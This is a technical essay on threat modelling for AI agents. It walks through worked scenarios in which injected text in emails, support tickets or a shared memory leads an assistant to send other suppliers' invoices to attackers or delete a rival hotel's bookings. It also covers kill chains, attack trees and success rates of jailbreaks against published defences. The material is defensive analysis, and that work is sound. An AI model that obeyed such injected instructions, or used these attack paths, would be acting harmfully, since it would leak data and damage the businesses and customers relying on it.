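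"An outsider" or "a user" is too vague for the access field. The field should separately state what the actor knows about the model, which interfaces they can use, which permissions they hold, and how many attempts they can make. These facts vary independently, so a former employee may know a system in detail but have no access to it, while a new customer may be able to query it all day without knowing which model it runs.

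Researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge with three terms, which NIST (2025) defines in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and the settings used to train it. A *black-box* attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to query the model. A *grey-box* attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. White-box attacks mainly serve to test a system against the worst case, so auditors may work with more access than any likely attacker would have.

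NIST wrote these definitions for predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast, so applying them to an AI agent takes care. Suppose the accounts assistant runs on a model whose parameters anyone can download, but whose training data is secret. The fraud gang then has grey-box knowledge of the model, but it may know nothing about the assistant's instructions, its tools or the rule on outgoing mail, which probably matter more to the theft. A scenario that uses the term "grey-box" should therefore specify whether it applies to the model or the whole system.

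MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that is still updated, has a category called AI Model Access. It ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where the model's data comes from, such as the street in front of a camera. In between, an actor may get into the computer that hosts the model, use a public programming interface, or use a product that contains the model. MITRE notes that the level of access can change during an attack, so the access field should describe what the actor has at the start, and anything gained later should go in the sequence.

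NIST also lists what an attacker may be able to control, such as part of the training data, the model's parameters or the source code. The most ordinary capability on the list is *query access*, which means sending the model inputs and receiving its answers. The fraud gang has only part of this access, because it can get text to the assistant but sees no answer unless the assistant sends one out. It therefore can't easily learn why an attempt failed.

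### How a stranger can use someone else's permissions

The gang has no permissions at the company, but it can still get invoices out by using the assistant as a confused deputy. Suppose the assistant works under the login of the clerk using it. When the model obeys the stranger's email and requests another supplier's invoices, the invoice database checks the request, finds the clerk's login, and releases them. The check works correctly, but it only identifies the account that made the request and can't detect that the request originated with the stranger.

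Indirect injection therefore lets the stranger make use of the clerk's permissions without holding them. The stranger still can't log in and look around, and can act only through the assistant's tools, when the model follows the injected instructions.

In some deployments the stranger could do more than any clerk. MITRE warns that companies may connect agents to tools and data that users can't reach directly. An assistant whose own account has broad access might be able to open payroll files that nobody in the accounts department can open. So the permissions entry needs two parts, one for the permissions the actor holds and one for those the actor could use through someone or something else. At Meta the second part would have contained the employee's authority to change who could see the data.

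### How many attempts?

The number of attempts matters because language models don't respond the same way every time. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% chance per attempt, the actor has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, about 63% in 100, and more than 99% in 500.

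Real attempts are rarely independent. A filter that stops an email once will probably stop an identical copy, so the formula can overstate the danger. It can also understate the danger, because an actor who sees each result can improve the next attempt. The entry should include how quickly the actor gets feedback, any limit on the rate of requests, and the chance that someone notices.

Old assumptions about how many attempts an attacker will make are unsafe when the attacker is an AI agent. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruding agents' actions from a period of roughly four and a half days, an average of more than 160 an hour. A scenario author who imagines a person typing would probably guess far fewer.

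For the accounts assistant, the four facts might look like this for three different actors.

| | Fraud gang | Accounts clerk | Supplier of the invoice software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The address, and a guess that an assistant reads the mail | How the assistant usually responds and what it refuses | How the assistant calls the invoice tool |
| Interfaces | Incoming email | Conversation with the assistant, email, shared files | Every answer that the tool returns |
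| Permissions held | None | The clerk's own files and invoices | None in the company's mailbox |
| Permissions usable through the assistant | Those of the clerk or the assistant | Any that the assistant has beyond the clerk's | Those of the clerk or the assistant |
| Attempts | A few, mostly without feedback | Many, with immediate feedback, but under the clerk's own name | One at each lookup |

### An ordinary user who can change a shared memory

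A small change in access can rule out most of a scenario. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions about electronic health records. The agent saves past questions and answers in a memory that all staff share, and retrieves the most similar ones for each new question. The attacker, a user with no special privileges, asks questions that include a false statement about where one patient's data is stored. If the agent saves the statement and retrieves it later, a colleague who asks about that patient may get another patient's information.

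This user can ask questions through the normal interface as often as the rate limit allows, but cannot directly read or edit the memory. The user also has to know the patient's record number, which would be easy for many hospital employees to get and much harder for a stranger.

Sunil and colleagues tried 50 variants of the false statement on each of two models. When the memory was otherwise empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With six legitimate entries already in the memory, two of them about the same patient, success fell to about 7% and zero, respectively. Planting four false entries instead of two hardly changed the results, because the retrieval method favoured the correct entries. Retrieving ten entries at a time instead of three raised success to 38% and 27%.

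These figures come from one pair of patients and two small, older models, so they can't predict how often the attack would succeed at a particular hospital. They do show that what the memory already contains can matter more than the attacker's effort. The researchers expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital system with a very large memory, though a newly installed system might have few correct entries to protect it.

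Now suppose that this user cannot write to the shared memory, even through the agent, perhaps because the hospital gives each employee a separate memory. The actor, the model, the questions and the number of attempts could stay the same, but the agent would retrieve the false statement only for the person who wrote it. The colleague would get the right patient's record, so the scenario would have no victim. To affect the colleague, the attacker would have to get the statement into the colleague's own session, perhaps in a document that the colleague's agent reads. MITRE lists indirect injection as one way to plant entries in a user's personal memory. That would be a different scenario with a different interface, and it would need its own evidence.

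An ordinary permissions table could hide this distinction. In the original study, a table would correctly show that the user has no write access to the memory, because the agent does the writing. An author who copied that line into the access field would rule out an attack that worked more than half the time against an empty memory. Separate memories also have a drawback, since Sunil and colleagues' agent shares its memory so that one employee's questions can help the others. A hospital could keep the shared memory and have someone approve each new entry. The scenario would then need another step, in which the false statement gets past the reviewer.

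## Where does the attacker's input enter, and which boundary does it cross?

In the memory-poisoning study, a hospital employee got a false statement into the shared memory by asking the agent a question. The entry surface was the employee's prompt. If the scenario's author had written "the memory" in the entry surface field, they would have named the place where the statement ended up, and the hospital might spend its money guarding a database that the attacker never opened. The easiest way to find the entry surface of any system is to list its channels and ask who can write to each.

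Suppose a company that sells booking software to hotels runs a support agent. Any customer can file a ticket. The agent reads it, searches account records and earlier tickets, replies by email, and can change or delete bookings.

| Entry surface | Who can usually write to it | An example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | Anyone who can use the product | A question that a support worker types |
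| Retrieved documents and mail | Anyone who can send a message, edit a shared file or publish a page that the system finds | A support ticket that any customer can file |
| Tool results | The tool's operator, and anyone whose text the tool passes on | A guest's comment that comes back with a reservation |
| Tool descriptions, which explain to the model what a tool does | The tool's developer or operator | The email provider's description of its sending tool |
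| Stored memory | Anyone with direct write access | A note that any support manager can edit |
| Installed skills, which are packaged instructions or code for a task | The publisher, and whoever can install or update a skill | A refund skill from a public marketplace |
| Training data | People whose text the developer collects, and people who label or store it | Old tickets that the company uses to adjust the model |
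| Software dependencies | The maintainers of outside code, and anyone who takes over their accounts | The library that opens ticket attachments |

"A support ticket that any customer can file" is a usable description of where the attacker's input enters this agent. It specifies that the attacker must be a customer but needs no other standing, and that the attacker chooses the words. A tester could file a harmless ticket and check that it reaches the agent. "The model" would be too vague, because text from most of these channels ends up there. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a real equivalent on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A tool that connected AI agents to GitHub could read public issues, which are reports that an attacker could file, and could also open private projects.

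Some channels are open to more people than their names suggest. Only users should be able to write user prompts, but OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a crafted web address that made Copilot run a prompt without the user's consent. Similarly, a company's account record for a hotel may look like the company's own data, but the hotel probably filled in half the fields.

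*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on agents through the user's task, outside content, stored memory and installed skills. In the memory and skill tests, the memory or skill is already contaminated at the start, so the tests leave out how the attacker got in. That is reasonable for measuring a defence, but a threat scenario has to include the attacker's way in. If a bad note in the support agent's memory came from a ticket, the ticket is the entry surface and the note is a later step.

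With the researchers' own defence in place, attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time through the user's task, 1.0% through outside content, 6.7% through memory and 10.2% through skills. The attacks differed between channels, so these figures don't show which channel is most dangerous in general, but they are a good reason not to use a test of one channel as evidence about another.

Ruan and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the model's parameters or the software around it, which excludes attacks through training data and software dependencies. A planted ticket in the training data could affect the model months later, and deleting the ticket wouldn't undo the training. A malicious library runs as an ordinary program and doesn't have to pass through the context window, so a filter for injected instructions would probably miss it.

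### Why the context window has no reliable boundary

A ticket crosses a *trust boundary* when it enters the agent's context window, because it passes from a customer into a system the company trusts more. Marking that point on a diagram doesn't block malicious input.

Microsoft uses a narrower term, *security boundary*, in its servicing criteria for Windows, which explain when the company intends to fix a reported flaw with a security update. A security boundary logically separates the code and data of areas with different levels of trust. For example, one user can't read or alter another user's data without authorisation. Microsoft treats a component as a boundary only if it has explicitly named it as one. Some of this strictness belongs in a scenario's boundary field, which should record both where the level of trust changes and what, if anything, enforces a rule there.

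Nothing reliably enforces one inside the context window, and some notation from Ruan and colleagues helps to explain why. At step *t*, the software around the model, which they call the *harness*, builds a context *c*<sub>t</sub> from the task, the history so far, the memory and the skills. The model *M* then produces an output *y*<sub>t</sub> at random from a distribution that depends on that context:

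*y*<sub>t</sub> ~ *M*( · | *c*<sub>t</sub> )

Finally, the harness turns *y*<sub>t</sub> into an action *a*<sub>t</sub>, such as sending an email. By the time the model runs, the company's instructions and the customer's ticket are both part of *c*<sub>t</sub>. Willison says less formally that everything ends up in one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

The harness can label the ticket as untrusted, but the label is only more tokens in the model's input. Training can make the model much less likely to obey text under such a label, but it can't guarantee that the model won't. By contrast, when Windows checks whether a user may open a file, the text in the file can't affect the result.

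An attack can also be more likely to succeed than a developer thinks. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, discusses an October 2025 study by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of those defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Newer models may resist better, but the ReLeak attacks still got past Microsoft's classifier in 2026.

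### Boundaries that ordinary software can enforce

A company can enforce rules before text enters *c*<sub>t</sub> and after *y*<sub>t</sub> comes out. In both places an ordinary program makes the decision, and the wording of a ticket can't override that decision.

The search tool applies document permissions before records reach the agent. It checks which hotel filed the ticket and returns only the records that hotel may see. The check has to use the hotel's identity, not the agent's own account. Otherwise the agent becomes a confused deputy, and a hotel could use the agent's access to get records it may not see.

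Tool authorisation applies to the agent's outgoing requests. When the agent tries to delete a booking, the booking system can check that the booking belongs to the hotel that filed the ticket. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, recommends limiting permissions by task as well as by tool. An agent answering a question about invoices doesn't need to delete anything, even if other tickets sometimes require it to.

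Customer separation keeps each hotel's data, memory and running code apart from the others', but some kinds of separation are too weak to count as a boundary. In the Windows criteria, Microsoft warns that Windows Server Containers, which share the core of the operating system, are not meant for customers who might attack each other, and it recommends a more strongly isolated kind. So if the support agent runs code for several hotels, "each customer has its own container" is not enough for the boundary entry.

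Limits on outbound network access restrict the addresses that the agent can contact. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of a travel assistant that opens only web addresses returned by trusted sources, and none that it has constructed itself. A constructed address can carry stolen data, as it did in EchoLeak. The limit works only on traffic that passes through it, so the scenario's author needs to know about every service that can fetch a page for the agent.

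Human approval is the hardest of these to classify. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* describes two prompts in Windows. A standard user who attempts an administrator's task has to enter an administrator's password, but an administrator only has to agree to a warning. Microsoft did not count bypassing the warning as a vulnerability because it did not consider the warning a security boundary.

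The same distinction is useful for AI agents. Approval from a support worker who clicks "OK" forty times a day is closer to the second prompt, and Meta warns that users may confirm requests blindly. Approval is more like a boundary when the booking system holds the deletion until someone with separate authority, such as the hotel's owner, logs in and confirms it.

### Is a trained refusal a boundary?

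Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. *Jailbreaking* means getting a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. Brodt and colleagues call this privilege escalation, the usual term for an intruder gaining permissions beyond those the first break-in provided. They accept that a model has no user accounts or administrator rights in the ordinary sense. By "privilege" they mean the model's willingness to use an ability it was trained or instructed to withhold, and they regard the refusal as a privilege boundary.

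Companies that receive reports of flaws mostly draw the line elsewhere. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from the company's bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding bugs. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. It is also hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same bug, which matters when only the first person to report it gets paid. Finally, any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so a complete fix may be impossible. Google adds that jailbreaks still do real harm.

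Google started a separate AI bounty programme in October 2025 and kept this division. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, ask people to report content problems through the feedback button in the product, which records the model version and context that Google's safety teams need. Press accounts of the rest of the scope seem to conflict. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections among the exclusions, while heise online's *Google* reports that the programme accepts prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account. The most likely explanation is that Google excludes prompt injections that only affect the model's output and accepts those that affect somebody else's account.

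Microsoft's severity ratings depend even more openly on the victim. Microsoft (2023) announced the ratings to give outside researchers and its own engineers common terms for discussing AI flaws. In a later version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection "Critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything, and "Important" if the user has to click. Microsoft assesses harmful content separately and gives it no severity rating. It does not consider extracting a service's standing instructions a vulnerability, so a developer who hides a password in them can't expect Microsoft to treat the leak as its own flaw.

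Two Copilot flaws fit the pattern. The flaw in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26136* (2026) needed no user interaction, and Microsoft rates it Critical. The flaw in STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) needed some interaction and is rated Important. Their scores on the industry's common ten-point scale are close, at 7.5 and 7.1.

Brodt and colleagues and the vendors are partly answering different questions. A vendor has to decide whether it can reproduce, fix and pay for a reported bug, while Brodt and colleagues want to know what an attacker has to overcome. But even on their account, many attacks don't have to overcome a refusal. They note that injection alone may be enough if the attacker asks for something the model would ordinarily do. Forwarding an invoice is ordinary office work, so the fraud gang in the accounts inbox scenario may not need a jailbreak.

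The opposite case is a person who asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. No other user's account is at risk, and the chatbot's refusal may be the main barrier. A vendor's rule about other users would miss this danger, and vendors appear to know this. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but runs private campaigns on particular harms, including biological risks.

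It seems best to list a refusal as a control that works with a certain probability, and to keep the boundary field for rules that software enforces. The boundary entry for the biological weapon scenario would then accurately read "none enforced". Brodt and colleagues' term is still useful in the sequence, where "the attacker gets past the refusal" is a step that needs its own evidence.

A vendor's decision that a report is out of scope should not by itself lower a scenario's rank. OpenAI's public programme accepts reports of outside text hijacking a victim's agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check, and Google describes how hard it is to check behaviour that may occur once in a hundred tries. But an attack that works one time in ten would miss OpenAI's threshold and still be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it.

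### The lethal trifecta on the support agent

Willison's lethal trifecta is a quick check for the risk of data theft. The support agent has all three elements: private data in the account records, untrusted content in the tickets, and email as a way to send data out. A dishonest customer could file a ticket that makes the agent look up a rival hotel's guest list and include it in the reply. Removing any one element should prevent this, although removing each is harder than it looks.

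The company could remove the private data by letting the agent see only public help pages and the records of the hotel that filed the ticket. The dishonest customer could then obtain only information that the hotel already has. The agent would be less useful, because it could no longer search other customers' tickets for a solution to the same fault.

Removing the untrusted content is less practical, since reading customers' messages is the agent's job. Meta's equivalent for an email assistant is to process mail only from trustworthy senders. The booking company could replace the free-text ticket with a form of fixed choices, and send anything more complicated to a person. It would also have to stop the agent from reading any other field that customers fill in, including guests' comments.

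The company could try to keep stolen data from leaving by restricting whom the agent may email. Meta suggests trusted recipients as one option for its email assistant, but this fails for the support agent because the thief is the customer who filed the ticket and is therefore a legitimate recipient of the reply. A support worker would have to check each reply before it was sent, or the agent would have to write only for staff. The company would also need to block links and images that load automatically.

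Now suppose the dishonest customer wants to ruin the rival's summer season. The ticket gets the agent to delete the rival's bookings. No data leaves the company, so blocking every outgoing message would not help. An agent could therefore pass the trifecta test and still do serious damage. Willison acknowledged in November 2025 that the trifecta covers only data theft and that other attacks can be nastier.

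Meta's Rule of Two is meant to cover more. Under the rule, until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change state or communicate externally. The support agent would break this rule even with its outgoing mail blocked, because deletion counts as changing state and a live booking system is surely sensitive.

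Willison liked the rule but soon objected to Meta's diagram in a comment posted as simonw (2025). The diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, but he argued that this combination can do harm without any private data. For example, a ticket could get an agent that edits the company's public help pages to replace the support telephone number with a fraudster's. The agent holds no secrets, and its owner may not think of the pages as a sensitive system. Meta also warns that satisfying the rule does not sufficiently protect against other threats, including excessive privileges and agents' own mistakes.

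### Tracing a path through five zones

The trifecta describes what an agent has, not how an attack moves through it. To trace that movement, Schneider offers five zones: input surfaces, planning and reasoning, tool execution, memory and state, and communication between agents. The zones are meant to help a team find attack paths, which it then describes using existing lists of threats. The zones are numbered, but an attack doesn't have to follow that order and can skip zones or return to them.

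Suppose the booking company adds a second agent that manages bookings and lets the two agents share a memory. The dishonest customer's ticket could then take this path.

| Zone | What happens | Where trust changes | What software could enforce there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input surfaces | The support agent reads the ticket | From a customer's text to the agent's context | A form with fixed choices |
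| Planning and reasoning | The model treats the rival's closure as part of its task | Inside the context window | Nothing reliable |
| Memory and state | The agent saves a note that the rival is closing | From one customer's session to a shared memory | A separate memory for each customer |
| Communication between agents | The bookings agent reads the note and accepts it as a colleague's instruction | From one agent's claim to another agent's authority | A requirement that each request carry the identity of the customer who made it |
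| Tool execution | The bookings agent deletes the reservations | From an agent's output to the rival's data | A check on who owns the bookings; the owner's approval |

Schneider traces the whole path because a review of separate components can approve every component and still miss an attack. He imagines a team that applies STRIDE, a long-established checklist of threat types such as spoofing and tampering, to an AI office assistant. The mailbox has access controls, the retrieval system filters its inputs, only authorised people can change the model's instructions, and the tools check permissions. Each component passes, but an attack like EchoLeak would still work because it uses each of them roughly as the designers intended.

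Schneider bases this on his own security reviews and doesn't say how often component reviews miss such attacks. He accepts that STRIDE would find the problem if the team applied it to the attack path, so he objects mainly to where people apply the checklist. In the booking example, the ownership check is easy to overlook because the bookings agent is allowed to delete bookings. Reviewers can see the fault only when they trace the request back to a customer who lacks that permission.

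The zones cover the agent's working loop, so they help less with a malicious library that opens ticket attachments. That library could read the booking database directly, without the model planning anything or calling a tool. Schneider therefore finishes with a check against MAESTRO, a seven-layer model from the Cloud Security Alliance that includes the infrastructure the agent runs on.

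## Which steps must happen, and in what order?

The ticket's path through the five zones ends with the deletion, which has to come last because the bookings agent has no reason to delete anything until it reads the note, and the note doesn't exist until the support agent has read the ticket. The zones don't show these dependencies, but a scenario's author can show them by writing each step in three parts: the condition it needs, the action, and the condition it creates.

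| Condition needed | Action | Condition created |
|---|---|---|
| A customer account, and an agent that reads tickets | The customer files a ticket claiming that the rival hotel is closing | The claim is in the support agent's context window |
| The claim in the context window, and a shared memory that the agent can write to | The support agent believes the claim and saves a note | The claim is in the memory that both agents use |
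| The note in the shared memory | The bookings agent reads it as a colleague's instruction | A request to delete the rival's bookings |
| The request, and a booking system that accepts any deletion from this agent | The booking system deletes the bookings | The rival has lost its reservations |

Every condition in the first column must come from an earlier step, the actor's initial access, or a fact about the system, such as the shared memory. If an author can't find a source for a condition, either a step is missing or the attack doesn't work. "The attacker compromises the agent" is too vague for the table because it doesn't show what the attacker needed or what became possible afterwards.

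*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea in a compact notation, with premises P<sub>1</sub> to P<sub>n</sub> above a line and a goal, C, below it. C *can* succeed when all the premises hold. It might still fail, since a model may read the ticket and ignore it.

### Steps that can run in parallel

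Suppose the dishonest customer also runs a hotel and wants the rival's guests to book there instead. The customer then needs both the deletion and some empty rooms at a good price. Neither depends on the other, so the customer can arrange them in either order or at the same time. Only the last step, in which stranded guests look for another hotel, has to wait for both. This is why NIST calls the events in a threat scenario "partially ordered".

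The distinction affects how much warning the company can expect. If the deletion takes one day to arrange and the rooms take five, doing them in strict order would take six days, but the customer could arrange both at the same time and be ready in five. It also affects what staff can infer from an alert. If they see the note in the memory, they know that somebody filed a ticket, but they learn nothing about the rooms.

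### A small attack tree

An *attack tree* has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. Under AND, the attacker needs every branch. Under OR, any one will do. For the accounts inbox, a small tree might look like this:

```
GOAL: the gang obtains other suppliers' invoices
AND
├─ The gang's text enters the assistant's context window
│  OR
│  ├─ in the body of an email
│  └─ in a document attached to an email
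├─ The model treats the text as an instruction
├─ The assistant can open other suppliers' invoices
└─ The invoices leave the company
   OR
   ├─ the assistant sends them without approval
   └─ a clerk approves the message by mistake
```

The company can defeat this attack by reliably blocking any one of the four main branches. Blocking only one side of an OR may achieve little. For example, if the company makes staff approve every message, a careless clerk could still approve a harmful one.

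The tree doesn't show the order of events, and it mixes actions with conditions that already hold. For example, the company gave the assistant permission to open the invoices when installing it, so no step in the attack has to grant that access. An author therefore also needs the step table.

Schneider finds that the goal is the hardest part of a tree to write, because a vague goal leads to vague branches. He suggests writing it as an "evil user story", in the format software teams use to describe what customers want. The gang's story would be "As a fraud gang, I want the assistant to send me other suppliers' invoices, so that I can imitate them." If nobody can say who would want the goal, Schneider thinks it is usually a worry rather than a threat.

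### The seven stages of the promptware kill chain

A tree starts from one system. A *kill chain* is a general list of the stages that attacks tend to go through, and an author can check a scenario against it for missing steps. Brodt and colleagues propose seven stages for attacks that begin with a malicious prompt.

| Stage | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context window | A channel that the application reads |
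| Privilege escalation | The model does something it would normally refuse to do | Unnecessary if the request is an ordinary one |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt gets the model to find out which files and tools are within reach | Unnecessary if the attacker planned for a known product |
| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond one use of the model | A store that the application will read again |
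| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Persistence, and access to untrusted internet content |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | Shared data, messages or broad permissions |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, takes money or causes other harm | The application's permissions and tools |

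In the traditional kill chain for computer networks, reconnaissance comes before the break-in. In an attack on an AI system, it comes after the malicious prompt has reached the application, because an attacker who puts a prompt on a public web page may never have seen the application it ends up in.

Instructions can persist in two ways. Those in an old email or document have no effect until a search retrieves them. Those in an assistant's long-term memory can enter every later conversation, whatever the user asks about.

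The stages are only partially ordered. Command and control needs persistence, but an attack can steal data without either. Brodt and colleagues warn that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and that the boundaries between stages are not always sharp. So a scenario's author shouldn't invent a lateral movement step just to include every stage.

Brodt and colleagues applied the seven stages to 36 prominent studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

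| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | With persistence | With lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 8 |

No case in 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in the last period. That makes 22 cases, although the paper's abstract says "at least twenty-one". None of the 36 cases had more than five stages. Only two had command and control that worked through prompts, and only one had reconnaissance. The paper gives the number of 2024 cases with persistence as both five and six, but lists five.

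The trend is probably real, because assistants gained memories, tools and connections to other software over those years. Its size is less certain, because three cases are a poor baseline. Many of the 36 cases are also researchers' demonstrations, so the counts partly reflect what researchers chose to attempt and publish.

The counts also depend on generous definitions. EchoLeak counts as persistent because the attacker's email sits in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it. Six of the 12 persistent cases in the last period are of this kind, and a stricter reader might exclude them.

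A longer chain of steps does not mean a larger loss. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over about $47,000. That attack had three stages, fewer than the five in Morris II, a self-copying email attack that researchers had demonstrated earlier that year.

### What happens before the first prompt

The promptware chain starts when the attacker tries to get text into the model, so it leaves out most of the preparation. MITRE's ATLAS covers more of it. Version 2026.07 has sixteen *tactics*, which are the aims an attacker may have at some point in an attack:

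- before or around entry: reconnaissance, resource development, AI model access, AI attack staging and initial access
- inside the system: execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defence evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, and command and control
- towards the goal: collection, exfiltration (getting data out) and impact

ATLAS doesn't require the tactics to happen in any particular order, so the grouping is only a reading aid. The tactics' identification numbers don't show an order of steps either. Lateral movement has the highest number because MITRE added it last, in October 2025.

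The two lists use some of the same words differently. In ATLAS, reconnaissance means gathering information to plan an attack, and exploring a system from inside is called discovery. An author who moves a step from one list to the other should check the definition. ATLAS lists defence evasion as a separate step, while Brodt and colleagues treat it as something an attacker may do at several stages.

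*AI attack staging*, which has no equivalent in the promptware chain, means preparing an attack on a particular model, for example by training a substitute model to practise on. An attacker may be able to do this offline, where the victim can't observe or stop it.

Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 attack scenarios against machine-learning systems: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They set out the order of tactics for all 12 database cases and for 14 of the papers. In six of these 26 sequences, the attacker staged the attack, evaded a defence and then caused the impact. Four others began with reconnaissance, followed by model access, initial access and staging.

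Six cases contain no initial access step. Someone who alters an image so that a model misclassifies it may not have to break into anything. Staging comes after initial access in four cases, but before it in an attack that poisoned VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files. In one research paper, evasion and exfiltration occupy the same place in the order.

These sequences are useful for checking a draft scenario, especially for systems that classify images or files. They are weaker evidence about AI agents because the collection draws heavily on older attacks on other kinds of models.

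### Why every component can pass while the path fails

Schneider's imagined team applied the STRIDE checklist to each component of an office assistant. The checklist covers six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

In the booking example, the same kind of review could find no problems. The ticket form accepts tickets only from real customers, only the company's agents can write to the shared memory, and only the bookings agent can ask for deletions. These answers are all correct, but the rival still loses its reservations.

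The claim about the rival's closure came from a customer, but the note in which the support agent saved it doesn't record that. A reviewer who examines the bookings agent alone therefore sees only an instruction from another agent.

Schneider describes the same pattern in a customer service system with four agents. A customer's hidden instructions pass from the agent that sorts requests to the one that looks up information, and then to the one that changes accounts. A supervising agent logs the change as legitimate because every message followed the rules. Schneider adds that STRIDE has no natural category for an attacker's text that keeps influencing later decisions.

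Path review can also miss threats. A team can finish a list of components, but it can trace only the paths that somebody thinks of, and each new tool or agent adds more paths. The team could easily trace ten attacks through the model and overlook an unpatched server. Schneider therefore recommends adding path review to the older methods.

### How likely is the whole path?

Once the steps are in order, an author can estimate the chance of getting through all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the gang's emails get past the spam filter and into the assistant's context window. The model obeys one in five of those. When it obeys, it finds and opens another supplier's invoices half the time, and when it has the invoices, the message leaves the company four times out of five. The chance per attempt is

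0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, or 4%.

These are *conditional* probabilities, meaning each applies only to attempts that got through the earlier steps. The last one should therefore be measured on messages with invoices attached. If the company used its ordinary mail instead, it might find that 99% gets out and overestimate the danger.

If each attempt has a 4% chance of success, 50 independent attempts would give the gang a chance of 1 − 0.96<sup>50</sup>, or about 87%, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent, so in the table the first attempt stays at 4% and only how the attempts affect each other varies.

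| How the attempts are connected | Chance of at least one success in 50 |
|---|---|
| They are independent | About 87% |
| The assistant can either always open other suppliers' invoices or never, with even odds | About 49% |
| After each failure, staff have a 10% chance of noticing and blocking the gang for good | About 29% |
| After ten failures, the gang finds wording that the model obeys three times in five | More than 99% |

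The second row is the easiest to miss. The author might have put 0.5 on opening the invoices because the outcome varies from day to day, or because they don't know how the company set the permissions. In the second case, repeating the attack won't help the gang, because the permission will be the same every time. The author could replace the 0.5 with a 0 or a 1 by checking the settings.

Freysa released its money on the 482nd attempt. The person who succeeded may have learned from earlier failures, so this result doesn't show that each attempt had a 1 in 482 chance of success.

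### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported on 30 October that the attack seemed to have started from one engineer's laptop and that there was no evidence of AI. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi noted that no keys had leaked, because Binance's own systems had signed the withdrawals.

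In its initial report on 3 November, Binance described a much longer sequence, which Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) summarises.

| Date | Action | What it gave the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| June | An employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with | The roles of people on the wallet team |
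| September | A second engineer downloaded malicious code after interviews for a fictitious job | A computer from which to reach internal systems |
| 20 October | The attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool | Control of two wallet developers' computers |
| 29 October | They used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script | The cryptocurrency |

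Binance noticed the June download, replaced the computer and changed the employee's credentials. This removed the attackers' access, but they still knew who worked on the wallets. The FBI blames a North Korean group for the attack, which North Korea denies. According to Cybernews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 billion attack*, Binance also detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If the same group was behind many of them, its attempts were far from independent, because it learned something useful even from the failure in June.

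The first two steps probably didn't depend on each other. Nothing in the public account suggests that the attackers needed the names from June to trick the second engineer in September. But they could use the results of both steps in October, when they needed a way into the company and some idea of whose computers to take over. In an attack tree, the June and September steps would be separate branches under an AND node.

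Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post that what was new about the Binance attack was the use of the victim's own AI tool. UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* reports his reasoning that security experts usually worry about attackers who bring their own AI. The rest of the attack needed no language model. It relied on an infected package manager (a program that installs other software), a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and deployment permissions that were too broad.

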